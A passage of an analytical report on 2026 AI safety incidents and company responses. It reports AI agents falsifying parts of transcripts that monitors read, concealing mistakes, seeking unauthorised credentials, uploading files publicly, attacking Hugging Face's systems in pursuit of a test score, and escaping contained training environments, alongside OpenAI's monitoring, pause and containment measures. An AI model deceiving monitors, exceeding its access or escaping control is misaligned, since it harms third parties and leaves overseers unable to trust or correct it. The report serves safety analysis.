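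Monitors may also be unable to rely fully on the records they read. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two organisations may be describing different records, but a developer that relies on monitoring needs to know which description is right.

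### Other incidents on the same route

The Hugging Face breach was unusually severe, but other incidents also pointed to this route. In September OpenAI disclosed six more, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin report that models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they weren't authorised to use, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between supposedly isolated training environments.

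OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions on real systems during tests, which contributed to the company's decision to raise its misalignment rating to "low". *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports Meta's disclosure that a model under development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its setup. Three developers reported similar events within months, so one company's unusual evaluation is unlikely to explain them. Meta's case also suggests that a developer's analysis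 has to include its contractors.

OpenAI has set a deadline of six business days for disclosing future cases that are ready to publish, and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer. Analysts have far too few accident records, so regular disclosure could be valuable even when each incident is small. But the company decides which cases qualify, and legal or security obligations can delay the release of details.

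### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before resuming it. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August, covered its latest models intended for release. This pause was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

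These measures responded to both the incident and the concern about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the responders in June would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it, provided the system had ranked the alert as serious enough.

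These changes didn't immediately close the route. On 20 September another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again. TechSpot reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* that the company's "kill switch failed". OpenAI had already identified the danger, spent weeks strengthening its defences and accepted substantial research delays, so the second escape is evidence that finding a route can be much easier than blocking it.

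Eight days later, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in frontier training, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the 2025 framework, a company could train and test a model below the Critical level and make its main safety argument just before release. A safety case for training has to be made earlier and explain why the training itself is acceptable.

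According to the November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI aims to contain its models during research. It tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and for public release it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

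These stages fit the 2026 incidents much better than a single decision about release does. Staff still have to make the difficult judgement of when a model is safe enough to move to the next stage, where it will have more access.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way, though OpenAI put it more mildly, promising to "evolve" the framework. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. It has therefore changed many of its practices but has not yet replaced the thresholds it wrote in April 2025, and outsiders can't check whether the new version would have required stronger protections before the July test.

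### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a different kind of mistake. The company had identified the bioweapons route, decided that its models needed filters, and built them, but it left them off for many exchanges with contractors for 11 months. It found no misuse.

The filters were introduced in May 2025 and the gap was disclosed in August 2026, so a continuous 11-month gap must have included February 2026, when Anthropic rated the known-weapons risk "very low but not negligible". That rating was too favourable to the extent that it relied on filters covering this traffic. The size of the error depends on who the contractors were and what other protections applied to them. They were probably easier to identify than anonymous customers, which would have deterred some misuse.

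The absence of misuse in 133 million unfiltered exchanges is reassuring, but less so than it might seem. The number of people matters more than the number of exchanges, because one person can account for thousands of them. If 10,000 people had access and one person in 100,000 would try to build a weapon, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 would try. Anthropic would then most likely have found no misuse even if the missing filters were important.

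To prevent this gap, somebody had to check that the safeguard was running everywhere the analysis assumed it was. A better list of pathways would not have prevented it. Similarly, a building owner has to test the sprinklers on every floor instead of relying on the plans.

### From an incident to a probability

One incident is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. After July, nobody can reasonably assume that agents without communication tools will stay isolated, or that a model is harmless to outsiders until its release. Whatever the total risk, analysts can also use an incident to learn which protections failed and which would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software from its public products.

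Estimating how often such incidents will happen is much harder. Suppose a company has one serious breach in a year, and breaches occur independently at a steady rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one breach every 40 years to between five and six a year. The real uncertainty is larger, because models and safeguards change within months and some incidents may go undetected. A model that hides its actions well would cause fewer known incidents.

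The step from a breach to a catastrophe is even more uncertain. The Hugging Face incident was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product of the agents' pursuit of a better test score. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which is fair as a description of what its models could do. But analysts can't tell from it how often agents with similar abilities would cause mass casualties, or what a group of agents with a more dangerous goal would do.

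### Who gets to investigate

Outsiders can learn from an incident only if they can see the evidence. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research more than a thousand full transcripts, and the investigators spent six days on its premises. METR praises this openness and says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

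OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. METR could therefore say a lot about why the agents attacked, but much less about why OpenAI's staff had missed or misjudged the warnings. The staff's errors are at least as important for assessing the quality of the company's threat model.

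METR has since asked for broader access in such cases, so that investigators can run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggests that the law should require companies to submit to independent investigation after sufficiently severe incidents. The case for compulsion is fairly strong, because a company can otherwise limit an inquiry to the questions it is comfortable with. A legal duty would also reduce the pressure on METR, which acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly out of concern that harsh treatment could discourage companies from inviting investigators at all.

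In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that communicating with METR, one of OpenAI's reviewers, was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".
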